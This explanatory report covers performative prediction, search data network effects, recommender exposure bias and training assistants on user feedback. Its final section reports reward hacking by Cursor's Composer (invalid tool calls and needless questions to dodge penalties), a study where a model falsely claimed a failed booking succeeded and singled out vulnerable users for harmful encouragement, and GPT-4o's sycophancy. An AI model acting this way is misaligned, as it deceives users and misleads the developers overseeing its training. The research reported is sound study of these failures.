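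A stable solution can be terrible, as a pricing example in ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* shows. With invented numbers, a shop charges 2 for a product, has 100 buyers, and loses 25 of them for each price increase of 1. Its algorithm treats the latest demand as fixed, so a higher price always looks better while anyone is still buying. If it retrains in small steps, it will keep raising the price until it reaches 6, where nobody buys. This price is stable because when demand is treated as fixed at zero, every price brings in nothing. The best price is 3, which would bring in 225 from 75 buyers.

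To find that price, the shop has to learn how demand responds, for example by trying different prices. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) analyse an algorithm for finding optimal models that splits the population in half, deploys a slightly different model to each half, and moves towards the one with better results. One objection, raised in ICLR Blogposts, is that deploying several models on different populations only to collect data would be highly unethical. This objection is serious for loans or medical care but much weaker for small changes to a navigation app's routes, and companies already run experiments of that kind.

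### When the influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers cases where the model's influence is weak, but a recommender may affect what people watch more than the quality of the videos does. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can still find something useful in such cases if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal.

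Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with the highest predictions the best places on the page. The average watch time is

outcome = a × signal + b × current prediction

where the signal might be the video's quality, a is its strength, and b is the strength of the feedback. A positive b makes predictions self-fulfilling, and a negative b makes them self-defeating. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of d times the square of the prediction, which favours smaller predictions. Without the penalty, the best new prediction is simply the average outcome. The penalty divides it by 1 + d:

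next prediction = (a × signal + b × current prediction) / (1 + d)

The predictions converge from every starting point only if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. They then approach a × signal / (1 + d − b). The table shows what happens when a and the signal are both 1 and the first prediction is 0.

| b | d | Successive predictions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Predictions and outcomes both approach 2 |
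| −1.5 | 0 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | Predictions swing ever more widely around 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | Predictions grow without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.156, 1.367 | Predictions approach 2, outcomes approach 4 |

With b = 0.5, each round halves the forecast's distance from 2, the value at which it comes true. With b = −1.5, a forecast of 0.4 would come true, but each retraining overshoots it and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. With b = 1.5 and no penalty, every increase in the prediction raises the outcome by even more. A penalty of 1 makes the forecasts settle, but they stay too low because people watch longer than predicted in every round and the penalty pulls each new prediction back down.

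The predictions still rank the videos correctly. If a second video has a signal of 0.5, its prediction approaches 1 and its watch time approaches 2, so it stays below the better video. This is enough for a platform that only needs to rank videos, but a platform that used the same predictions to plan its server capacity would buy only half of what it needs.

Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90% on display and 10% on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. The formula supports this, but with a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error. The conclusion also depends on every item having the same b. Suppose the better of two videos has a signal of 1 and a b of 0.2, while the other has a signal of 0.8 and a b of 0.6 because it gains more from a good place on the page. Without a penalty, their predictions approach 1.25 and 2,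 which is the wrong order. A penalty of 3 restores the right order, with predictions of about 0.26 and 0.24, because it shrinks the part of each prediction that comes from feedback. Hardt allows for such differences and acknowledges that the stable predictions may then no longer line up with the signal.

A stable signal need not be quality, either. It is whatever part of the outcome the model does not influence, and that could include a lasting taste for misleading headlines. The proof also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. A voice assistant whose non-native speakers have all left does not meet this condition. (Hardt extends the result to language models that train on a mix of human and generated text.)

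### Measuring the feedback from two retrainings

The developer cannot work out b from data collected before deployment, but can work it out from how much the predictions change with each retraining. In Hardt's formula, each change is b/(1 + d) times the one before. In the last row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.375, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying by 1 + d, which is 2, gives b = 1.5. The developer can then calculate the signal and switch directly to the model that would be stable without the penalty, even if retraining would never reach it.

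That model may not be worth having. For b = 1.5, its prediction is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2. This satisfies the formula, since 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2, but people cannot watch a video for a negative number of minutes. The video with a signal of 0.5 would get −1 and rank above the better one. No positive forecast can come true, because the outcome always exceeds it. The estimate of b is useful here mainly as a warning that the feedback is too strong for an accurate forecast.

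The method fails if the predictions do not move, because it then divides zero by zero. Close to convergence the changes are small, and random noise in the data can obscure them. The method also fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds. For example, if b = 0.5, there is no penalty, and the signal rises from 1 to 1.2 after the first retraining, the predictions are 0, 1 and 1.7. The method then estimates b at 0.7 and the stable prediction at 3.3, but the correct values are 0.5 and 2.4. Two retrainings are not enough to tell whether such a change has occurred.

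Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an alternative in which each prediction is recorded and used as an extra input when modelling the outcome. This can work if the old predictions contained some deliberate randomness. If they varied smoothly and followed exactly from the same facts about each person, an analyst may be unable to separate their effect from that of those facts.

### Stability for any response

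Farina and Perdomo's result on online algorithms requires no condition on how people respond, but the solution is a random mixture of models rather than a single model. An online algorithm updates its model each time new data arrive. It has "no regret" if its average loss eventually falls below, or comes arbitrarily close to, that of the best single model for the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer runs such an algorithm and then chooses at random among all the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture generates.

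The proof works because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to predictions can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the developer doesn't need to know how it reacts. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each observation, has a no-regret guarantee if the loss is convex. So does retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, if the loss is strongly convex.

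In the school example, retraining on the average of all past outcomes gives forecasts of 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and so on, approaching 50%. The forecasts stop swinging widely, but the school still alternates between helping every student and helping none.

With a mixture, two identical loan applicants may get different scores depending on which model the bank draws. Reaching a stable mixture can also take many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their faster method needs roughly k × log(1/e) deployments for a model with k parameters, where e is the tolerated shortfall from perfect stability. With the earlier method, the number grows in proportion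 to 1/e or even 1/e².

They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case when e is small. For a model with 1,000 parameters, this means thousands of deployments, so the guarantee is impractical for most modern systems. When influence is weak enough for the original theorem to apply, or exactly at its limit, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the faster method's mixture to get a single stable model.

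### A world that also changes by itself

Lee and Zrnic study data that come partly from people's response to the model and partly from a source the model does not affect. If the outside source supplies a share α of the data, retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. Outside data can therefore make retraining converge when it otherwise might not. For instance, if εβ/γ is 1.5, a 40% share of outside data lowers this bound from 1.5 to 0.9.

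The stable model moves whenever the outside data change. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance that the stable model moves. So retraining works well when the outside data change slowly and badly when they change erratically.

A test of this theory used records of 30,000 credit card customers and a simulated response in which people adjusted their data to improve their scores. A larger share of outside data increased the excess loss over the stable model when that data changed at random in each round, and reduced it when the data stayed fixed. Both results fit the theory, but the stable model used for comparison may itself be far from the best.

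### What the theory leaves out

In its basic form, the distribution map depends only on the current model, so, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. In practice, borrowers carry old defaults into new applications, and listeners' tastes reflect years of recommended playlists. Because loans take years to repay, a bank that retrains annually learns from outcomes that several of its earlier models helped to cause. People may also stop reacting to a model once it has been wrong too often.

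Researchers have accounted for some of these complications. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on online algorithms to data that depend on the whole history of models. But their guarantee compares the algorithm with other models only on the data that arose, not on the data that would have arisen if the developer had used another model from the start. The second comparison is the one that matters if years of recommendations have narrowed people's tastes.

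Convergence is harder to guarantee when competing models affect the same outcome, as when several navigation apps influence traffic. An earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues requires the square root of the sum of the companies' squared εβ/γ values to be below 1. Four companies with a value of 0.6 each would pass the original test separately, but their combined value is 1.2, which fails this one. Farina and Perdomo remove this condition too, again by accepting a mixture.

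Researchers have tested hardly any of this theory on a live system. Perdomo and colleagues checked their theorem on a public credit dataset with simulated reactions from applicants, and according to ICLR Blogposts, that dataset became the field's default. Such simulations confirm that the algorithms behave as the mathematics predicts if people react as the researchers assume, but they can't show that people do react that way. Experiments such as the one that rearranged search results measure how strongly people respond to a single change, but they don't follow a model through repeated retraining.

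A post in ICLR Blogposts calls performative prediction "a cursed field" because its motivation is practical but developers know so little about the distribution map. Most of the theorems also assume a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. In the post's simulation, gradual retraining of a small neural network reached a stable point. This shows that convergence is possible outside the proven conditions, but it is weak evidence about how a large recommender would behave.

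A model that is guaranteed to be stable can still be inaccurate. Farina and Perdomo cite constructed cases in which stable models have the highest performative risk of all. A model with the lowest possible risk can also leave people worse off than one with the highest. In the school example, forecasting a 50% chance of graduation for every student gives the lowest possible squared error, 0.25, but the school then helps nobody and no one graduates. Forecasting 0% for every student gives the highest possible error, and every student graduates.

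## Do more users make a system more accurate?

Retraining on users' data can distort a model, but it also has an obvious benefit. Every search, click and purchase is an example to learn from, so a popular service collects more training data than its rivals. If the data improve the service and the improvement attracts more users, the leader pulls further ahead. Economists call this a data network effect. (A network effect of any kind makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it.)

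The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much the extra data improve the service and how many people the improvement attracts. Suppose 100 new users improve a service enough to attract 100 × g more, those attract 100 × g² more, and so on. If g is 0.5, the original 100 eventually become 200. If g is 0.01, they become about 101, and the loop hardly matters. If g is 1 or more, growth continues until something else stops it, and one company may take the whole market.

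### Common and rare searches

A search engine learns from the links people click after typing a query. Suppose 60% of the people who type a certain query want link A and 40% want link B, and the engine puts the link with more clicks on top. (This example ignores, for now, that people click more on whatever is on top.) After one click, the engine has a 60% chance of putting A on top. After 9 clicks the chance is 73%, and after 99 it is 98%. Thousands more clicks can add only two points. Extra data therefore improve the results little for a query like "weather" and much more for one that only a few people have typed.

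Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, measured the difference with the help of Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. Ordinary records can't settle the question, because common queries may simply be easier to answer. The experiment therefore compared results for the same query with different amounts of data:

1. Cliqz took the queries that its users had typed into any search engine during one week of April 2020, sorted them by popularity into five groups, and drew 1,000 at random from each.
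2. It produced results for each query with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. The algorithm and the index of web pages stayed the same. To halve the data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks recorded for each link and rounded down.
3. The researchers collected results for the same queries from Google and Bing.
4. Two research assistants and 563 online workers rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

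The table combines traffic shares with ratings from the supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*. The gains are differences between regression estimates that adjust for the query and the rater.

| Queries | Share of searches | Gain from 10% to 100% of the data | Gain from 50% to 100% | Cliqz's rating with all its data | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
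| Most popular | 11% | −0.05 | 0.00 | 6.13 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 6% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 5.97 | 6.17 |
| Less popular | 10% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 5.94 | 6.16 |
| Rare | 18% | 0.73 | 0.13 | 4.99 | 5.77 |
| Rarest | 56% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 4.70 | 5.70 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that for the three more popular groups, quality levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data. By the last doubling of the data, those groups had practically stopped improving, while the rarest queries still gained 0.31 points. People typed each of the rarest queries only about once a week, but the two rarer groups together made up 74% of all searches. These rarer queries are also where Cliqz fell well behind Google.

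Ten times as much data raised Cliqz's rating for the rarest queries by almost as much as the gap between Cliqz and Google. Another tenfold increase might not have closed the gap, a question Klein and colleagues leave open. Part of the gain came from returning any results at all. Cliqz returned nothing for about half the queries with 1% of its data and for 3% with all of it, and the researchers gave each empty page the lowest rating.

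Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets, which would probably have made it worse. But rounding click counts down probably exaggerates how much rare queries lose. A link with a single click disappears as soon as the data fall to 90%, although a random sample of 90% would usually have kept it. Cliqz could not provide a further test because it announced its closure two days after the experiment.

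Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, report a related experiment on live users in China. A smaller search engine had been using the market leader's autocomplete service to help generate its own search suggestions. According to Klein and colleagues, removing that access lowered the suggestions' click rate by 4.6%. The smaller company's algorithm could adjust to the loss, so this figure includes the effect of its adjustments.

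### What Bing would gain from Google's data

Better results attract new users only if people notice them and are willing to switch. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used Bing's internal records to estimate the value of data and a field experiment to estimate how users respond to quality.

In the records, the click-through rate (how often people clicked on the top result) rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches for the same query. Other things may change as a query becomes more popular, so Allcott and colleagues counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing its top result. By their estimates, going from 1 search to 5,000 adds 6.1 percentage points to the click-through rate, while going from 300 to 1,900 adds 1.5. Unlike the ratings of Cliqz's most popular results, this curve never levels off, but each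 further percentage point takes far more data than the last. With Google's data, Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

The field experiment followed 2,354 desktop users through a browser extension. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For a random part of this group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the worst ones on top. People rated those results as less relevant, but Bing's market share fell by 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

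Allcott and colleagues combined the two estimates in a simulation of the US desktop market. Sharing Google's click data left its market share at 88.9% and was worth about one cent per user per year. The feedback from users to data to quality added only about 1% to any change in market share, which corresponds to a g of roughly 0.01. Familiarity with Bing had a much larger effect. When asked to choose a search engine, 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing. Of those who had accepted the $10 and tried Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it.

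Allcott and colleagues describe the data part of their analysis as speculative. They estimated the value of data from new queries only, and two months is a short time to observe how people respond to quality. Even so, the result is compatible with the Cliqz experiment, because Bing already had a lot of data. In Klein and colleagues' study, Bing's results for the rarest queries scored 5.46, much closer to Google's 5.70 than to Cliqz's 4.70. A new search engine would have more to gain than Bing. Bing's existing users would also get slightly better results even if nobody switched.

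### The order to share Google's data

US judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained illegal monopolies in general search and search text advertising. In September 2025 he ordered the company to give competitors some of its search data and to supply them with search results and adverts. A technical committee is to implement these requirements and establish privacy protections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

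Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. It argued that sharing the data might expose trade secrets that it could never recover, even if it won its appeal, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Competitors that could receive the data include AI companies such as OpenAI. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on 3 February, as Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. On 7 May, Mehta refused to suspend the sharing because it was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He left Google free to ask again.

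The order therefore stands, but both sides are appealing and have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also disagree about what the order requires. Google objects that the government's proposed measures go beyond what the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

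A similar dispute is under way in Europe. SiliconANGLE's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals* (2026) reported the EU's order in July. In late September, Google asked an EU court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). If sharing goes ahead in either place, researchers will be able to compare rivals' results before and after the change, which would be much better evidence than a simulation.

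### People can click only on what they see

More use may not make a system more accurate if it keeps collecting the same kind of data. A recommender learns little about a video it never shows, since a lack of clicks could mean that people dislike the video or have never seen it. Researchers call this exposure bias.

More users don't always make a system more accurate, because it may collect data only on the options it shows. Suppose a platform can show each user one of two videos. People who see video A click on it 10% of the time, and people who see video B click 12% of the time. The platform shows each video 100 times and, by chance, A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. It then shows only the video with the higher recorded click rate, which is A. With more data, its estimate for A settles at the correct 10%, but this is still above the 8% it recorded for B, so it keeps showing the worse video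 however many users it gains.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated recommenders that learn from choices their own recommendations have influenced. The simulated users had fixed tastes but only a rough idea of how much they would enjoy each item, and they were more likely to choose items near the top of their list. Because the researchers knew every user's tastes, they could compare each recommender with an ideal one that ranked items perfectly for each user.

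When the recommenders trained only once, people with similar tastes made slightly more similar choices than with the ideal recommender, but the effect soon faded. When the recommenders retrained repeatedly, the choices stayed too similar, with no gain in enjoyment. The users who did worst tended to be those whose choices had converged most. A recommender can therefore seem to have learned a group's tastes when its own recommendations have partly shaped the group's choices. The simulation can't show how large the effect is in practice, because that depends on how closely real people follow recommendations and how often new items arrive.

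Experiments on real platforms have had mixed results on how recommendations affect diversity. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) found that recommendations based on other customers' behaviour concentrated a large North American retailer's sales on fewer products. Individual shoppers could still buy a wider range than before, but many of them discovered the same few products. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite pattern on Spotify. Personalised podcast recommendations increased listening by 29%. Each listener's choices became about 12% less diverse, but podcast listening across all users became about 6% more diverse.

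The comparison group in the retailer's experiment saw no recommendations, while the one in Spotify's saw podcasts that were popular in their demographic group, a list that already steers people to the same shows. Neither experiment tested whether learning from these choices made later versions of the recommender less accurate. An ordinary comparison of two versions could not easily test this, because both usually train on data from all users.

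### Showing people something else

The simplest remedy for exposure bias is random exploration, in which the platform sometimes ignores its own ranking. Suppose it picks one of the two videos at random on 10% of visits and shows A on the rest. Over 100,000 visits, B appears 5,000 times and gets about 600 clicks, enough for the platform to learn that B is better. It then switches to B but keeps exploring, so A still appears on 5% of visits. The average click rate rises from 10% to 11.9%, slightly below the 12% it would reach if it showed only B.

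Exploration takes few visits in this example because there are only two videos. A platform with millions would have to show poor videos on a large share of visits to measure every video this well. Platforms usually explore only items that already look promising, which takes fewer visits but can miss an item that the model has badly underestimated.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether exploration was worthwhile on a large short-video platform. The researchers divided both the users and the videos between the two versions of the system so that neither version would learn from the other's data. Exploration increased the number of videos that gained an audience, and the researchers linked a larger supply of such videos to a better experience for users over time. A short test that counted only immediate clicks would have recorded the clicks lost to exploration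 and missed most of this benefit.

A platform can also correct its click data for how often it showed each video. Over the 100,000 visits, A appeared 95,000 times and got 9,500 clicks, while B appeared 5,000 times and got 600. By total clicks, A looks almost 16 times as popular as B. The correction divides each video's clicks by the probability that the platform showed it, which gives the clicks the video would have got if it had appeared on every visit. The result is 9,500 / 0.95 = 10,000 for A and 600 / 0.05 = 12,000 for B.

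If the platform had shown B on only 0.1% of visits, each click on it would count 1,000 times, and a few accidental clicks could change the ranking. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap brings back some of the bias. If the platform never showed B, no correction is possible. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) applied such corrections to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. In live tests, the corrections raised viewing by less than 1%, which is still a lot of viewing on a service of that size. But the method corrects only for what people saw, so it cannot distinguish clicks made out of interest from clicks made to shape future recommendations.

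### When badly served users leave

More users can also make a system worse for some of the people it serves, as when the voice assistant lost its non-native speakers and, with them, their recordings. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this process with one equation for each group:

next users = current users × retention(error) + newcomers

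Retention is the share of a group that stays, and it falls as the group's error rises. After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average error across everyone who remains. A small group has little influence on that average.

Suppose the assistant has a single setting, s, which runs from 0 (fully tuned to native speech) to 1 (fully tuned to non-native speech). It misunderstands a fraction s² of native speakers' commands and (1 − s)² of non-native speakers' commands. Training minimizes the average error by setting s to the non-native share of users, so if 40% of users are non-native speakers, s is 0.4. Each month, 10% of users leave for unrelated reasons, a fraction of the rest equal to their group's error rate give up on the assistant, and 100 new users from each group join.

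| Month | Native users | Non-native users | Native error | Non-native error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 240 | 16% | 36% | 24% |
| 5 | 421 | 218 | 12% | 43% | 22% |
| 10 | 499 | 183 | 7% | 54% | 20% |
| Long run | 873 | 127 | 2% | 76% | 11% |

The company would see its users increase from 600 to 1,000 and its average error fall by more than half. But the assistant would have become almost useless to non-native speakers, even though as many of them as native speakers try it each month. The initial imbalance only determines which group ends up worse off. If the company started with 308 users from each group, both would have an error of 25% and the numbers would stay level, but any small difference between the groups would grow by about an eighth each month. Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that a model that starts out fair can become unfair without any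 change in the training method.

The developer could instead minimise the error rate of whichever group the assistant serves worst. In the example, this fixes s at 0.5 and both groups' error rates at 25%. Native speakers' error rate rises from 16% to 25% immediately, and the company ends up with 615 users instead of 1,000. A company that cares only about its total number of users would therefore have no reason to protect the smaller group. The losses are this large because one setting has to serve everybody. A larger model that could recognise an accent and adapt to it might improve results for non-native speakers with little loss to others.

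Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is a form of distributionally robust optimisation that gives no weight to examples with errors below a threshold and extra weight to those with the largest errors. This limits the average error of any group that makes up at least a chosen share of the data, and the developer does not need to know who belongs to which group. The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system for text in African American English and Standard American English, and it made users in the minority group more satisfied. All the participants were paid crowdworkers, so the result is only indirect evidence about who would keep using a real product.

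Protecting smaller groups means putting more weight on fewer examples, which makes the model more sensitive to chance. Mislabelled recordings also produce large errors, so the method may fit the model to labelling mistakes. If everyone in a group has left, reweighting can't help, because the data contain no examples from them. The developer then has to find former users, or people like them, and pay them for new recordings.

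## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' reactions?

A click on a search result shows which of a few links a user chose. An assistant writes something new each time, so its developer has no list of options to compare. But users still react to its work by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, complaining in their next message, or keeping or deleting the code it wrote. A developer can turn these reactions into a reward signal, but training then reinforces whatever gets a favourable reaction, whether that is good work or flattery.

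### From reaction to reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. In a common version, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, the ideal result is:

new odds of reply A over reply B = old odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

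Here β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, a slight difference in reward has a large effect. Suppose a chatbot gives flattering replies 20% of the time and candid ones otherwise. Candid replies score 0.80 on a quality check and flattering ones score 0.76, but users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the candid replies and 80% of the flattering ones. The developer combines the two signals, and β is 0.01.

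| Weight on thumbs-up | Flattering replies after training | Replies with a thumbs-up | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 70.7% | 0.797 |
| 30% | 23% | 72.3% | 0.791 |
| 40% | 55% | 75.5% | 0.778 |

A moderate change in the weight makes flattery the usual reply. Anyone comparing the three versions by their ratings would choose the last, which has the lowest quality.

Users react to only some replies, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reaction to any reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict "Love" reactions. Across ten past updates of a chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. The paper still warns against using the prediction alone, because the prediction mainly captures positive tone.

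Reactions to code have the same weakness, though they seem more objective. GitHub originally tuned Copilot, its programming assistant, for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code.

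### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor whose AI model, Composer, can read files, run commands and change a program. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company explains how it trains Composer on live reactions. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.) One round takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from programmers' work with the current version.
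2. It converts their reactions into rewards. Daily Dose of DS, which dates the announcement to March 2026, gives two examples: whether the programmer kept an edit, and whether the next message expressed dissatisfaction.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters.
4. It runs the new version through its own tests, including one called CursorBench, and releases it if the results are no worse.

Besides improving the assistant quickly, the speed ensures that nearly all the reactions are to the version Cursor is training. Cursor says that training on older reactions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

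Cursor reports that in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error with them. The first two measures also closely resemble the rewards, so they are better evidence that the training worked as designed than that the code got better, since a programmer may keep an edit that contains a bug or give up without complaining.

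An earlier project shows why the choice of measure matters. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the editor's autocomplete in a similar way. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers had fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

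Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In the first of two cases Cursor describes, Composer sometimes made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file, and Cursor discarded those examples from training. Suppose a kept edit earns +1 and a rejected one −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples.

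In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but part of the reward was based on edits, and Composer could not lose reward for code it didn't write. With the same invented rewards, asking a question scores higher than making any edit with less than a 50% chance of success, even when the request is clear. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

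### Do real users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code, so on this view each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem they can fix.

Cursor's own examples give this argument little support. The company noticed the excess of questions through monitoring, and it doesn't say that complaints revealed the broken calls. In both cases, the reward didn't reflect a problem that users were having. Programmers may well have been annoyed, but that helps correct a model only if their annoyance affects the reward or an engineer learns of it.

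Some hacks also please users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

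In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behave normally with everyone else. If the share of good ratings in that 2% rose from 40% to 90%, the overall share would rise by one percentage point, which would appear as an improvement in an A/B test. Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

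The researchers told the simulated users what to favour, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that Cursor's argument applies to problems users can detect before their feedback is collected. A programmer who runs the code and sees it crash can catch a false claim that it works. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, so a security flaw that appears three months later won't affect that round of training. Cursor expects reactions to become rarer but clearer as its model takes on longer tasks and users judge finished work.

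### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential.

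The update combined changes to memory, fresher data and the use of feedback, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It then went through several checks:

- **Offline tests**, which use prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** showed that users liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it stood out from several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.
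- **Hands-on testing** raised a warning. Some of the experts who tried the model said that it felt slightly off, and staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and prolong conversations.

OpenAI released the update based on the A/B results. Users' approval had therefore shaped both the training and the choice of which version to release, so the A/B results could not correct errors that came from training on approval. OpenAI overruled the hands-on testing, which was the check that did not depend on users' approval.

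Complaints came immediately. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began returning to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This may be why the A/B tests were misleading, since a compliment that users rate well the first time can irritate them after many repetitions.

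OpenAI was much less certain about the cause inside the model. Its "early assessment" was that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial separately. It thought the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a firmer internal conclusion, that staff had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Measuring the thumbs signal's contribution would require comparing versions trained with and without it, which neither account does. The signal, added in April, can't be the whole explanation, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged.

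Research on other models also suggests that flattery has several sources. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, giving nine comparisons. After learning to imitate example answers, but before training on people's preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came from a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. That stage raised one model's rate of agreement with users' opinions from 82% to 94%.

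These developers used fixed sets of preferences, so the study doesn't rule out a problem with the live ratings that OpenAI added. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) has more direct evidence on live ratings, from over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or dictating a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were much lower when users had sent such a message and regretted it, but remained above average when users had adopted a false belief, a mistake they can't mark down unless they notice it.

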